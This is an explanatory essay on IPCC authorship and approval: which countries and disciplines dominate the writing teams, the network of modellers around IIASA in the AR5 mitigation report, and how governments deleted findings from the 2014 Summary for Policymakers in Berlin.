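Influence matters most in the Summary for Policymakers, which is widely read. Hughes's *The Politics of Approval* counts the authors who drafted the summaries of AR5 and AR6 across all three working groups. Fourteen countries supplied 60 per cent of them. The United States accounted for 14 per cent and Germany and the UK for 10 per cent each, so about a third of the drafters came from three countries. (Hughes's wording could also mean a third of the 60 per cent, but this seems less likely.) American institutions supplied about 10 per cent of all authors in AR6, which suggests that the American share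 is somewhat larger among the summaries' drafters, though the comparison is rough because Hughes combines two assessments.

The co-chairs choose the drafting team after consulting the support unit, the wider Bureau and the chapter authors. By convention they pick two people from each chapter, including at least one coordinating lead author. They look for people who can summarise well and explain the science confidently to government delegates. Those requirements are sensible, but they favour fluent English speakers who have time for extra unpaid work.

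Leadership posts and drafting places tend to go to the same countries. Of the fourteen countries, all but the Netherlands had a co-chair or another Bureau member, and the Netherlands had co-chaired Working Group III in the two assessments before AR5. Hughes notes that Brazil, India and South Africa have become important contributors to the summaries. For AR6, South Africa co-chaired Working Group II, India co-chaired Working Group III, and Brazil co-chaired the task force on emissions inventories. Winning an office may help a country's scientists get drafting places, but it is equally possible that countries with strong climate science win both. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

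Contributing authors and reviewers are even more likely than the chapter teams to come from industrialised countries. In the first four assessments, these countries supplied 90 per cent of contributing authors, whom chapter teams tend to recruit from colleagues and acquaintances. From the second assessment to the fifth, experts from developing countries made up 28 per cent of the authors on average but only 13 per cent of the reviewers.

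### Who gets heard

The IPCC pays none of its authors, and the support they get from their employers varies widely. A university in Europe or North America often regards IPCC authorship as part of a professor's job, and may pay for a research assistant to gather papers and manage references. Debra Roberts, who worked in South African local government and co-chaired Working Group II for AR6, told Tandon that the employers of people like her often saw no value in IPCC work. AR6 was also unusually long, with three special reports and a pandemic. Roberts noticed a "drop off" in involvement among the authors under the most pressure and with the fewest resources, many of them from the Global South.

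A survey by the IPCC's task group on gender gives some idea of how common these problems are. The group wrote to 1,520 people who had worked on IPCC reports, and 533 replied. More than half named lack of time as a barrier. Almost a third had trouble getting access to computers or research materials, and the same proportion lacked financial support from their own country. Only 65 per cent agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully. Since just 9 per cent of the replies came from Africa, the survey may well understate the difficulties there.

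Travel costs seem to be a smaller obstacle than access to journals. Prabir Patra, an Indian-born climate scientist at a Japanese research agency, told Tandon that the IPCC almost always covers some or all travel costs for participants from the Global South. Saheb called journal access the biggest problem. The authors' main task is to read the literature, and much of it is in journals that only rich universities can afford. The UN Environment Programme provides access for some authors, but Saheb found the arrangement very complicated to use.

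The IPCC holds its meetings in English, which puts authors working in a third or fourth language at a disadvantage when an argument speeds up. Officially, authors may cite research in any UN language, but Saheb said that in practice almost everything they cite is in English. A scientist who knows the Arabic or Spanish literature on a subject has trouble getting it into the chapter if colleagues can't read it.

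Cultural norms about speaking up also affect who gets heard. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, who co-chaired Working Group I for AR6, noticed that authors who had grown up in the United States or Europe were used to speaking up in brainstorming sessions and contradicting the person in charge. Many authors from Asia thought this rude and waited to be given the floor. She hired a company to train all her authors in working together. A tight schedule can also silence people without anyone meaning to exclude them. When one of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees asked some of the louder authors about their behaviour, they said they felt they had to push things through because the deadline was so close and the issue so important.

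A doctorate from an American or British university helps with nearly all of this, because it gives a scientist fluent academic English, practice in arguing with senior colleagues, and co-authors whom Bureau members may know. José Marengo, one of the eight people with the most IPCC author roles, was born in Peru and took his PhD in the United States before moving to Brazil. Emilio Lèbre La Rovere, another Brazilian author, trained in France and came to climate research through French colleagues. Both rightly count as southern scientists. But many southern authors have built their careers through northern academic networks in this way, and a northern-led team probably finds them easier to listen to than colleagues who trained and published at home. A rising share of southern authors may therefore bring in fewer new perspectives than you would expect from the percentages.

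Technical support units can make these inequalities worse or better. As Hughes has argued, a unit tends to bring the outlook and contacts of the rich-country institution that hosts it. Its staff also collect applicants' citation counts and similar scores for the Bureau, and these measures favour people who publish in major English-language journals. But the units also suggest many of the people who make author teams more balanced. One of Standring and Lidskog's interviewees described searching for better nominations from Africa and pointing out leading researchers whom Bureau members might have missed if they had looked only at academic scores.

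*Adverse Climate*, a preprint by some AR6 authors, describes colleagues from the Global South whose contributions the group brushed aside, even in discussions of supposedly objective science. It warns against celebrating diversity figures while the balance of power stays the same. Personal accounts like these can't show how often this happens, but they fit with the survey, in which about a third of respondents did not agree that developing-country authors could participate fully.

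### How much of this can the IPCC fix?

Defenders of the IPCC's record point out that it assesses published research, most of which comes from rich countries. PreventionWeb's *ANALYSIS-Climate science struggles with 'blind spots' in developing nations* reported in 2021 that scientists in developed countries carry out the bulk of climate research, which leaves gaps in knowledge about the effects of climate change on poorer countries. A Reuters ranking of the 1,000 top climate scientists, published the same year, placed more than three quarters of them in Europe and North America and only five in Africa. Papers by northern authors also tend to attract more citations. Roughly one in ten of AR7's authors are from Africa, so by this standard African scientists are far better represented in the IPCC than in the literature.

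Whether rich countries dominate depends partly on what their share of authors is compared with. The Global South has about three quarters of the world's people, and 42 per cent of AR7's authors work there. The North therefore has more than twice its share of authors relative to population, but probably less than its share relative to published research.

How much research a country publishes depends partly on money, though, so it isn't a neutral yardstick. The United States spends more than 2.5 per cent of its GDP on research and development, while no country in sub-Saharan Africa spends more than 1 per cent. When a Bureau uses publication records to choose authors, that gap affects both the evidence and the choice of people to assess it. More southern authors would help with only part of the problem. They may know of regional studies that a northern team would overlook, and Masson-Delmotte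 believes that mixed teams make sharper assessments even in physics, but no author can assess studies that nobody had the money to carry out.

The pool of nominees also limits whom the IPCC can choose. In an IPCC survey, only about half of the Focal Points that replied from developing countries and economies in transition had nominated anyone for AR4, compared with more than 90 per cent of those from developed countries. The pool limits gender balance too. Masson-Delmotte recalled that about 30 per cent of the applicants for Working Group I's part of AR6 were women, and women made up 27 per cent of the authors. To reach parity, the Bureau would have had to choose women at more than twice the rate of men.

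This defence is much less convincing for things the IPCC does control, such as how meetings run, who drafts the summaries and what help authors get. At the time of the first assessment, a special committee on developing countries set out the obstacles, including poor information, too few people and too little money. The IPCC let the committee lapse at the end of that cycle, and Tandon heard many of the same complaints more than thirty years later. Journal access has been particularly slow to improve, although buying it for a few hundred southern authors would not require reforming universities worldwide. Working Group I's support unit persuaded several publishers to give its authors free access during AR4. The plan was to extend this to every working group for AR5, but Working Group III could only offer a database and encourage authors to share papers.

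There has been some recent progress, partly with outside money. For AR7, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, is paying for stipends, equipment and travel so that early-career scientists from the Global South can assist chapter teams. ICTP, an international physics institute in Trieste, coordinates the project with the InterAcademy Partnership. The project is meant to give coordinating lead authors from developing countries the kind of support that many northern ones already have. If it works, it should increase their influence more than raising the southern share of authors by a few more percentage points would.

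The remaining objection is that choosing authors for balance can leave the IPCC with less expertise. The InterAcademy Council raised this concern about regional chapters in 2010, and one coordinating lead author from AR4 complained in reply to its questionnaire that half the lead authors on the chapter were not competent. Other authors have since said that excellence should come first and that universities are the place to deal with inequality. These opinions deserve some weight, since they come from people who worked on the reports. But a colleague who can't access the relevant journals, has no assistant and is writing in a third language may look incompetent without being so.

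Balance is also unlikely to force a Bureau to accept weak candidates often, because the IPCC had between five and six nominees for each place in AR7. The risk is greatest in narrow fields, where the few experts may all work in two or three rich countries. Even there, the minimum for developing-country authors is low enough that a Bureau can appoint the specialists it needs and achieve balance through its choice of other authors.

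## Do economists and modellers dominate the IPCC's work on cutting emissions?

The complaint that economists dominate the IPCC is about Working Group III, which covers mitigation. Physical scientists write most of Working Group I's report, and economists have never been numerous in Working Group II. Economists led most chapters of Working Group III's 2014 report, part of AR5. A few dozen researchers, many of whom worked with computer models of energy and the economy, accounted for more than half of that report's citations to its own authors' work. The claim that economists and modellers held the influential positions is well supported for AR5 but weaker for AR6. There is much less evidence on whether a different team would have reached different conclusions.

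### Who wrote the 2014 report

*Embed the social sciences in climate policy* (2015), by the American political scientist David Victor, reports that nearly two-thirds of the 35 coordinating lead authors on AR5's mitigation report were economists. Victor was the only political scientist among them. Fewer than a third of Working Group II's 64 coordinating lead authors were social scientists, and about half of those, roughly ten people, were economists.

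In *Patterns of authorship in the IPCC Working Group III report*, Corbera, Calvet-Mir and colleagues (2016) studied the whole writing team of about 270 people. They collected the authors' CVs, recorded where each person had trained and worked, and mapped who had published with whom. Economists and engineers dominated the team. There were few sociologists, human geographers and political scientists, and they had little part in the co-authorship networks. Two of the four researchers, Esteve Corbera and Matthew Paterson, had helped to write the report, so they knew the process from the inside, but they also came from the kind of social science they thought the IPCC neglected.

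More authors had trained in the United States and Britain than anywhere else, including many who counted as representatives of southern countries. Authors from Brazil and India had much closer ties to this northern core than authors from China or Russia. Only 7 per cent of the authors worked for an international organisation at the time, but Corbera notes that the World Bank and three UN bodies were among the ten institutions that the most authors had passed through. The researchers doubted that recruiting from more countries would widen the range of views as much as people had assumed.

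They also found a core of 20 to 30 people who often published together. In *Whose Views?*, a post for the Canadian policy centre CIPS, Paterson described them as mostly continental Europeans who collaborated on large modelling exercises. Of the 20 most connected authors, 85 per cent had worked on an earlier assessment and half had worked on three or more.

Most of these exercises use integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system, land use and the climate in one set of equations. A research team typically starts with a limit on warming and adds assumptions about population, economic growth and the cost of each technology. The computer then searches for the cheapest combination of changes that stays within the limit. The result is a "pathway", a set of figures for how much coal, solar power or forest the world would have in each decade. Working Group III gathers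 hundreds of these pathways and compares them.

### The group of 44

Two of the four researchers, Hughes and Paterson, went back to the data in *Narrowing the climate field* (2017) to find out who the central authors were and what they had in common. They counted 279 people, including the co-chairs and a few support staff who were active researchers. They checked how many of each person's papers the report cited, and sent a survey to 275 authors and co-chairs. They then picked out 44 people who had either one of the 20 highest scores for "betweenness" or more than 15 papers cited in the report.

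Betweenness is a measure from the study of social networks. Here, the network links any two authors who have written a paper together. An Indian forestry expert and a German energy economist may never have worked together, but someone who has written with both connects them. An author who lies on many of the shortest routes between other authors has high betweenness, and may hear about new projects early, introduce colleagues to one another, or influence who gets invited to join. Because the score is based only on co-authorship, it does not measure how much someone said in chapter meetings or whether others listened.

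Since 38 people passed the citation test, 14 of the 20 authors with the highest betweenness must also have been among the most cited. The other six qualified only through their position in the network.

Of the 44, 39 were men, 27 were European and 17 were economists. Economics was the most common discipline, but most of the group came from other fields, so the claim that economists dominate fits the people who led the chapters better than it fits this core group. The core group mainly had modelling in common. The authors at the centre of the network had worked largely on the three chapters that relied most on large-scale scenarios, and 13 of the 44 had some role in the chapter on pathways for transforming the economy.

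Only 14 of the 44, or 32 per cent, had never worked on an IPCC assessment or special report before, while the IPCC counted 73 per cent of AR5's authors as newcomers. Returning authors already knew the routine and many of their colleagues at the first meeting. One southern author outside the group told Hughes and Paterson that they felt "alone", and another said that the most eminent authors mainly talked among themselves. A northern author wrote that it was very hard to be heard if you were "not from specific very rich countries, or male, or an economist".

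Hughes and Paterson admit that their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, though they doubt that different ones would have changed much. A bigger limitation is that they picked the 44 for being central, so it is unsurprising that they are well connected and widely cited. The useful findings are about what else the 44 share, such as their sex, region, experience and employers.

### IIASA's place in the network

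The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a leading centre for integrated assessment modelling near Vienna, stands out among the employers. Nineteen of the 279 had worked there at some point, including five who were there while writing the report. Ten of the nineteen were among the 44.

Hughes and Paterson mapped a network around IIASA, made up of those nineteen people and everyone in the writing team who had published with any of them. It included 99 authors, or 36 per cent of the team. Of the 44, it included 34, or 77 per cent, compared with 28 per cent of the other 235 authors. It also included 53 per cent of the people who drafted the Summary for Policymakers and 69 per cent of those who wrote the annex on metrics and methods, which set out how the report would measure and compare options.

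Some of this gap was bound to appear, because Hughes and Paterson chose the 44 partly for their position among co-authors, and anyone with dozens of co-authors has probably written with at least one of nineteen people who had worked at IIASA. The same effect would inflate the figures for any large institution, but Hughes and Paterson found a much stronger association with IIASA than with any other. Just over half of the authors who had ever worked at IIASA were among the 44, compared with 40 per cent for Stanford, which came second.

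IIASA also coordinated the Global Energy Assessment, a large 2012 review with chapter teams and rounds of peer review much like the IPCC's. Sixteen of the 44 worked on it, including three who were new to the IPCC, and 14 of the mitigation report's 16 chapters cited it. Hughes and Paterson see IIASA as a possible gatekeeper, since working with its researchers may help a newcomer become an IPCC author and then an influential one. The evidence fits this explanation, but also a less troubling one. IIASA exists to bring together researchers from different countries, so people who are good at large collaborations may be drawn to both it and the IPCC.

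The other well-connected institutions were four American universities and the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Universities in Beijing, Tokyo, Mexico City and Rio de Janeiro each supplied several authors but had weaker connections to the core. The University of Tokyo's position was similar to that of the universities from emerging economies, so national wealth alone does not explain which institutions were at the centre.

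### Whose work the report cited

Leaving aside earlier IPCC reports, the report cited nothing by 49 of the team's 101 southern authors (49 per cent), compared with 22 of its 178 northern authors (12 per cent). It also cited nothing by three of the 35 coordinating lead authors, all from the South. The 38 most cited people made up 14 per cent of the team but received 53 per cent of the citations to its members' work. Twenty-five of them were based in the European Union, eleven in the United States, one in Brazil and one in South Africa.

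These percentages cover only citations to the team's own papers. The report also cited a great deal of work by outsiders, so the percentages do not mean that 38 people produced half of its evidence.

Hughes and Paterson suggest that the gap may exist because Southern authors published less or published in languages their colleagues could not read. A third possible reason is that a Bureau sometimes chooses people for their experience in a ministry or a power company, which rarely leads to journal articles. Whatever the reason, chapter teams tend to judge their members by their publications, so an author whose work is missing from the reference list has a harder time arguing that the team has misread the literature.

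### Publishing papers for the next report

Authors can also influence citations. When the mitigation authors first met in July 2011, the people running the assessment asked each chapter team to look for gaps in the published research and think about how to fill them before 3 October 2013, the deadline for journals to accept any paper the report would cite. An author could therefore find a gap, organise a study to fill it, publish the study and then assess it for the IPCC. One lead author objected in the plenary that the IPCC had no business skewing research in this way.

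There is a good case for the practice, because the IPCC cannot do its own research and governments will be unhappy if a report has no finding on something they asked about. The new papers go through a journal's peer review, and outside experts can then criticise how the chapter uses them. But the practice weakens the separation between doing research and judging it, which is supposed to make an assessment more trustworthy than a collection of its authors' opinions.

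In the survey, 67 per cent of the respondents from the 44 said they had published work to fill gaps for AR5, compared with an average of 46 per cent for other participants. For the next assessment, the figures were 92 and 46 per cent. These percentages are uncertain because only 62 people replied to the survey, a response rate of 23 per cent. At that rate, about ten of the 44 would have answered, and 67 and 92 per cent correspond to eight and eleven people out of twelve. Authors with strong feelings about the process may also have been more likely to reply.

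The publication records are better evidence. Hughes and Paterson give the example of Detlef van Vuuren, a Dutch modeller. The report cited 73 of his publications and, by their calculation, 58 per cent of everything he had published since AR4. They infer that he had organised his career around the IPCC. They may be right, but a report on emissions scenarios would cite much of a prolific scenario researcher's work even if he hadn't planned for it.

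They also compared the papers that authors published before and after the first meeting. For the 14 newcomers among the 44, the report cited an average of one more paper per person from the later period than from the earlier one, which is a small difference. The number did not grow for the team as a whole. The change was clearer among 95 authors who each had between three and ten papers cited in the report. Their number of cited papers fell slightly, but on average they became connected to about 50 per cent more co-authors within the group. Working on the report seems to have affected whom they wrote with more than their output.

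The chapter on agriculture and forestry is the clearest case. All its authors except the review editors co-wrote a 2013 article on how far changes in land use could cut emissions without threatening food supplies. The report cited no other work by four of the chapter's 17 authors, and only one other work by each of another five, including one of the chapter's two leaders. A chapter team could therefore create its own evidence, but the practice can also bring colleagues who have published less into the literature.

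Integrated assessment modellers are especially well placed to do this. Once a team has built a model, it can run a new set of scenarios in months, and several teams can run the same scenarios and publish a comparison. A sociologist who wants to know why households in Lagos and Lima use more electricity as they grow richer may need years of fieldwork, and the results will not fit into a table of global emissions. With 27 months between the meeting and the deadline, gaps that a model could fill were more likely to be filled. Hughes and Paterson do not test this directly, but it would help explain why the modelling chapters were at the centre of the network.

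The IPCC's conflict of interest policy covers any professional or financial interest that could significantly impair an author's objectivity or give a person or organisation an unfair advantage. Holding a view does not count as a conflict if the author does not stand to gain personally. *Reforming the IPCC's Assessment of Climate Change Economics* (Chan, Carraro and colleagues, 2016) points out that this leaves it unclear whether a benefit to an author's employer counts as a personal gain. That question arises when a modeller assesses scenarios from his own institute. Banning such authors would remove many of the people who understand the models best, so it would be more practical to have somebody else write the passages that evaluate their work.

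### What changed in AR6 and AR7

Hughes and Paterson studied one working group in one cycle, and there is no equally detailed study of the mitigation authors in AR6 or AR7. The IPCC reports how many of its authors are women, newcomers or from developing countries, but *AR7 Climate Change*, its web page for the mitigation report now under way, gives no figures for disciplines. The page does list the expertise of the people who met in December 2024 to draft the outline, including governance, the sociological and cultural side of consumption, scenarios and finance. This shows that the organisers wanted a wide range of subjects, but not how many experts they had in each.

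The research that the reports cite offers a better comparison over time. *Past peak prominence* (Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam, 2024) analysed the evidence behind Working Group III's reports in all six completed assessments. Research using integrated assessment models was influential in every one, and the Summaries for Policymakers gave it more weight than its place in the evidence justified. A small number of men working in western Europe and the United States dominated this research, much as they dominated the group of 44. But *Past peak prominence* also reports that the models' influence fell in AR6.

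The IPCC may have trouble recruiting economists, even if they dominate some of its reports. Noy (2023), in *Economists are not engaged enough with the IPCC*, finds that the representation of economics in the assessments is declining, most noticeably in Working Group II. Chan and colleagues had already warned in 2016 that the IPCC was becoming unattractive to the best climate economists because of the workload, the long journeys to meetings and the friction with governments. All five had worked on AR5's mitigation report, one as co-chair of the working group.

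The biggest known change in AR6 was a new chapter on demand, which asked how people could live well while using less energy and fewer materials. Earlier reports had concentrated on supplying cleaner energy. *Inside the IPCC* (O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck, 2024) follows the chapter's progress as part of a five-year study that included attending twelve author meetings and conducting more than 200 interviews. Jim Skea, then co-chair of Working Group III, had argued for the chapter when the outline was being drafted. The chapter grouped the options into avoiding demand, shifting to cleaner services and improving efficiency, and judged them by people's well-being as well as by economic measures.

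Some authors resisted the new framework on principle, and others resented the extra work. "The Demand chapter is the perfect name; they keep making demands of us," one said. The chapter helped get the idea of "sufficiency" into the Summary for Policymakers for the first time, though the definition went into a footnote. Sufficiency means meeting everyone's needs within the planet's limits by avoiding unnecessary demand. O'Reilly and colleagues conclude that the older, supply-centred approach still shaped much of the report.

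### Does mitigation need this much modelling?

Defenders of the models can argue that they help answer questions governments ask. A government that has promised to help keep warming below 2°C needs to know how quickly the world would have to close its coal plants, and whether the land set aside for new forests is also needed for food. Interviews and case studies can't answer those questions, because the figures for energy, land and emissions have to add up across the whole world. Integrated assessment models were built to keep these figures consistent. Economics is also easier for a large team to summarise. Victor, a sharp critic of the IPCC's narrowness, concedes that mainstream economists mostly argue within a shared framework, while other social scientists often disagree about which framework to use. For example, some scholars of international law treat a treaty as a contract and would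 advise negotiators to write precise targets, while others think treaties work through social pressure and would prefer a bold, simple goal.

A further defence is that the IPCC reflects the research available. Callaghan, Minx and Forster (2020), in *A topography of climate change research*, sorted about 400,000 publications on climate change by subject and compared them with the IPCC's citations. In the third assessment, social science had a smaller share of the citations than of the literature. By the fifth, its share of the citations was 1.32 times its share of the literature, making it the most over-represented discipline. Political science was better represented than economics. Engineering and agricultural science were under-represented, and subjects such as cement, waste and biochar (charcoal that stores carbon in soil) were more than three times as prominent in the literature as in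 the citations. Callaghan and his colleagues concluded that any shortage of social science came from too little research or funding, not from bias in the IPCC.

This seriously challenges the critics, but it addresses a slightly different question. It covers all three working groups, and it counts citations, which do not show who led a chapter or which findings reached the summary. One of the three researchers, Jan Minx, had also been an editor of AR5's mitigation report. Most importantly, their search left out studies that do not mention climate change, and Victor argues that those studies contain the most useful social science. In 2015 he noted that no leading political science department had a tenured professor who worked mainly on climate change, but political scientists knew a lot about how countries cooperate, how voters react to new costs and why governments fail to carry out their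 own policies. If the IPCC searches only for papers about climate, it will miss most of this work and may conclude that little of it exists.

Victor wanted the IPCC to ask which policies have cut emissions and which have failed, how countries should share the cost, and how they should design agreements that governments will keep. He thought the 2014 report largely avoided these subjects. Its summary included an estimate that keeping warming to about 2°C might slow economic growth by only 0.06 percentage points a year. But readers had to search through dense tables to learn that only some of the models could reach the goal, and through the main report to learn that the low cost depended on simplified assumptions.

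Carbon dioxide removal shows how the choice of method can affect the advice. It means taking carbon dioxide out of the air, for example by planting forests, or by growing crops, burning them for energy and burying the emissions. AR5 brought these methods into its scenarios for staying below 2°C, and the IPCC's 2018 special report on 1.5°C used them in all its scenarios for that limit. O'Reilly and colleagues argue that over two assessments the IPCC made a speculative technology appear reasonable. Some authors objected. One woman from the Global South said that removal might not be socially acceptable, but it remained the dominant idea. Another author said it would take "a political miracle" to achieve the steep falls in emissions that the models produced. The IPCC tested whether its pathways would keep within a temperature limit, but not how likely governments were to carry them out.

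The modellers are partly right. If some emissions from farming or aviation can't be eliminated, the world can reach net zero only by removing an equal amount, whoever writes the report. But how much removal the world needs depends on assumptions about future costs, how fast governments act and how much energy people use. One of the four pathways that the 2018 report highlighted assumed much lower demand for energy, and so avoided the need to bury emissions from burnt crops. Modellers could simulate such a future once somebody had suggested it, which is a good reason to have people on the team who would think of it.

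Some modellers now accept much of the criticism. In 2021 Peng, Iyer and eight colleagues, including Victor and van Vuuren, called for models that better predict how societies and political systems would respond to warming, in *Climate policy models need to get real about people*. For *Expert perspectives on incorporating justice considerations into integrated assessment modelling* (2025), Low, Brutschin and colleagues interviewed 39 experts about how the models could take account of fairness. Suggestions included representing it better within the existing models, linking them to new ones and giving other disciplines more access. Some economists dissent too. New Economic Thinking's *The Role of the IPCC in Assessing Actionable Evidence for Climate Policymaking* describes a paper, co-written by the economist Terry Barker, that urges Working Group III to cater to a wider range of policies and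 offers an alternative kind of economic model as an example.

Better models would still leave out whatever people can't express in numbers, and adding more sociologists would not necessarily change what governments are willing to publish. Victor thinks governments find abstract global figures easy to approve because they do not single out any country. A finding that a particular policy failed in a particular place is harder to get approved. Paterson goes further, arguing in the CIPS post that the mitigation report could reach a consensus only because its authors came from such a narrow range of disciplines and places. He thinks that if the IPCC brought in everyone it should, the report would contain more useful ideas but could no longer claim to represent a consensus.

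Victor offered no test of this, and AR6 is some evidence against it, since the demand chapter challenged the usual approach and the working group still produced an agreed report. But the chapter was one of many, and its most contentious idea ended up in a footnote. Victor proposed leaving the consensus process in place and giving the most controversial questions to a network of science academies or foundations, which would publish short reports with a review process independent of governments.

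## How do governments approve the summaries, and what do they change?

IPCC authors need governments to approve their summary. In Berlin in April 2014, delegates to Working Group III deleted from the summary four figures comparing emissions from different groups of countries, and about three quarters of the text on international agreements. The authors thought this material was sound, and it stayed in the full report. Governments have much less power to add a claim that the report does not support. The main danger of approval is therefore that an accurate summary will leave out findings some governments dislike.

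### Approval, adoption and acceptance

Governments endorse IPCC texts at one of three levels, which the IPCC defined in its 2011 rules.

| Level | What governments do | Which texts |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree every line | Summaries for Policymakers |
| Adoption | Endorse the text section by section | The longer part of the Synthesis Report; overview chapters of reports on methods |
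| Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without going through the lines | The full reports of the working groups |

The Synthesis Report combines the findings of all three working groups. Its longer part is 30 to 50 pages long, and governments go through it roughly a page at a time.

Governments approve a working group's summary at a session of that group, and the plenary then accepts it. The plenary may not change the text, because every government can attend the earlier session, but a government that still disagrees can put its objection on record. Lead authors remain responsible for the chapters, and the cover of the full report must carry a statement that governments have accepted it but "not approved in detail". Authors may still have to revise a chapter to match the approved summary, and they must give governments a written list of the changes.

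### From draft to approved summary

The co-chairs write the draft with a small team of chapter authors, and governments comment on it twice before the session. According to *The Politics of Approval*, the team then has about two weeks to deal with the comments and does its most intensive work at the venue in the last few days. The co-chairs think carefully about when to send out the revised draft, because delegates who get it early have time to prepare stronger objections, while those who get it late may begin the week by complaining. Delegates often receive it a day or even an hour before the session opens.

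An approval session normally lasts about five days. Staff project the summary onto a screen and highlight the passage under discussion in yellow. Its authors sit on the podium beside the chair, explain what they have changed and point to the evidence in the chapters. Delegates ask questions and raise objections, and the chair presses them for exact wording. The authors then judge whether each proposal fits the chapter. Even the introduction can take a whole morning, because delegates can comment on it without specialist knowledge.

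When delegates can't agree in the full session, the chair sends the dispute to a smaller meeting, either a contact group or a huddle. A contact group has a scheduled time and usually two chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A huddle may be a few people in a corridor with a Bureau member in charge. Delegates ask the authors what a term means, send photographs of new wording to their capitals or phone a minister for instructions. They then take a compromise back to the full session, where another government may reject it. Experienced chairs let delegates talk at length on the first days to win their trust, and rely on that trust later, when time is short and the session runs through the night.

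Under rules the IPCC agreed in 1991, governments had to "use all best endeavours to reach consensus" and, if they failed, to explain their differing views and record them on request. A lone objector could therefore be named in a footnote while the other governments went ahead. This nearly happened in Madrid in 1995, when governments were approving Working Group I's part of the second assessment. Mohammad Al Sabban, the head of the Saudi delegation, objected to wording that a smaller group had settled without his delegation present. When Ben Santer, a lead author, lost his temper, Al Sabban replied that an author's job was to serve governments and not to have an independent opinion. Saudi Arabia withdrew the objection once it faced being the only country named in a footnote. The threat of a footnote is much weaker when a dozen countries object together.

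The rules give the authors little power, stating only that coordinating lead authors "should be consulted" to make sure that the summary agrees with the report. In practice, their judgement on whether new wording is accurate carries great weight, because approval signifies that the summary is consistent with the chapters. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia proposed weakening or qualifying the finding that greenhouse gases had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the published summary kept "very likely". But authors don't always win. At the session on impacts that year, one reportedly walked out after Chinese and Saudi objections lowered the stated certainty of a finding, though accounts differ.

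Although the authors can refuse sentences that go beyond the evidence, they cannot make governments keep true ones. If governments dislike a well-supported finding and can't agree on how to rephrase it before time runs out, they tend to delete it.

### Berlin, April 2014

Delegates from 107 governments met in Berlin from 7 to 12 April 2014 to approve the summary of AR5's mitigation report. Their biggest argument was about how to group countries. The authors' draft sorted them into the World Bank's four income classes and showed how each group's emissions had changed. Pidcock (2014) explained in *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* that emissions from industrialised countries had begun to flatten in the previous decade, while those from upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly.

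The timing made this highly contentious, because governments were negotiating the climate agreement they would reach in Paris the following year. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had set emission targets only for developed countries, which the UN climate convention lists in its Annex I. Unlisted countries with fast-growing economies had an interest in keeping that division. A chart that put some of them in a separate group with steeply rising emissions could support demands that they accept targets too.

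The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *12th Session of the IPCC Working Group III* (2014), a day-by-day account by a service that reports on UN environmental talks, sets out the arguments over grouping countries by income. The coordinating lead authors said that researchers use income widely, that it influenced emissions more than any other indicator they had assessed, and that four groups best kept similar countries together. Opponents replied that the World Bank's income classes had nothing to do with climate, that income ignores history, and that sorting countries by income at one date biases the results. Some preferred to divide countries into developed and developing, or into the five regions used in the full report. The authors answered that this would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions were still low.

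The objection about using a single date has some merit. Many countries reach upper-middle income through decades of fast growth, so a chart that groups them by their later income will tend to show fast-growing emissions. But a caveat could have addressed this. Some governments offered a footnote saying that the groups had no meaning outside the IPCC, but their opponents rejected it as insufficient. On the last day of the talks, the authors proposed keeping four groups much like the old ones but dropping the word "income" everywhere except in a note on methods, and this proposal also failed.

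On the Friday evening Ottmar Edenhofer, a German economist and one of the working group's three co-chairs, told the plenary that there was no consensus. He proposed deleting four figures, and the delegates agreed. The figures showed:

- total carbon dioxide emissions by region;
- total greenhouse gas emissions by income group;
- trends in greenhouse gas emissions by income group;
- carbon dioxide from fossil fuels by income group, counted both by where it was emitted and by where people consumed the goods.

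The contact group then tried to keep the accompanying text, but many participants opposed even the terms "developed countries" and "developing countries". The authors gave up two paragraphs and part of a third. One country suggested that the summary should at least point readers to the relevant figures and chapters. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt were among those that opposed any such reference, and the plenary removed two already in the draft.

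Germany also wanted the summary to say that ten countries had produced about 70 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry in 2010. Governments could not agree on this either, although it did not use the World Bank's classes. Some apparently objected to any comparison that showed who was emitting most.

The Bulletin does not name countries when it reports on contact groups, so the official record is a better guide to who objected. The IPCC (2014) lists thirteen governments that registered reservations about the income groups in the full report: the Bahamas, Bolivia, Egypt, India, Iraq, Jordan, Malaysia, the Maldives, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Syria and Venezuela. China is not on the list. Several governments submitted almost identical statements, arguing that fixed income groups distort the results and depart from the IPCC's usual practice, and that they would not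 be bound by the groups. Bolivia conceded that the classification might suit scientific results, but not policymaking.

According to the same statements, the income groups remained in three figures in the Technical Summary, a longer summary that governments do not approve line by line, and in six figures in the chapters. The groups also remained in the text of four chapters and an annex.

The second big loss came later that night. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist, had led the chapter on international cooperation with Zou Ji, and their section of the summary reached the plenary at about ten o'clock. *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (Stavins, 2014) describes how the co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. Several of the group's members, and perhaps most, were also negotiators in the UN climate talks, so they were reviewing an assessment of their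 own work. The group removed almost 75 per cent of the text, including nearly all the explanations and examples, sometimes because of objections from only one or two countries. The plenary approved what was left at about three in the morning.

Many of the week's other arguments ended in compromise. The draft had attributed 80 per cent of the growth in emissions between 2000 and 2010 to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia wanted to remove the words "fossil fuels" and measure growth from 1970, which would have made the fossil fuel share look smaller. The final sentence attributes about 78 per cent of the growth since 1970 to fossil fuels and industrial processes, and a similar share of the growth from 2000 to 2010. Several developing countries also tried to remove the finding that pathways likely to keep warming below 2°C would cut global emissions by 40 to 70 per cent by 2050. The finding stayed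 in, alongside figures for less ambitious pathways.

### Was the summary still credible?

Stavins wrote to the co-chairs five days after the session, and waited about another week to publish the letter so that it would not distract from the report. In his view, the process had "built political credibility by sacrificing scientific integrity". He thought the fault lay in asking negotiators to approve, unanimously, a critical assessment of negotiations in which they had a stake. He did not blame the delegates, who were doing their job. If the IPCC went on reviewing research on international cooperation, he wanted it to stop asking governments to approve that text. He also wanted it to direct the public to the Technical Summary and the chapters' own summaries.

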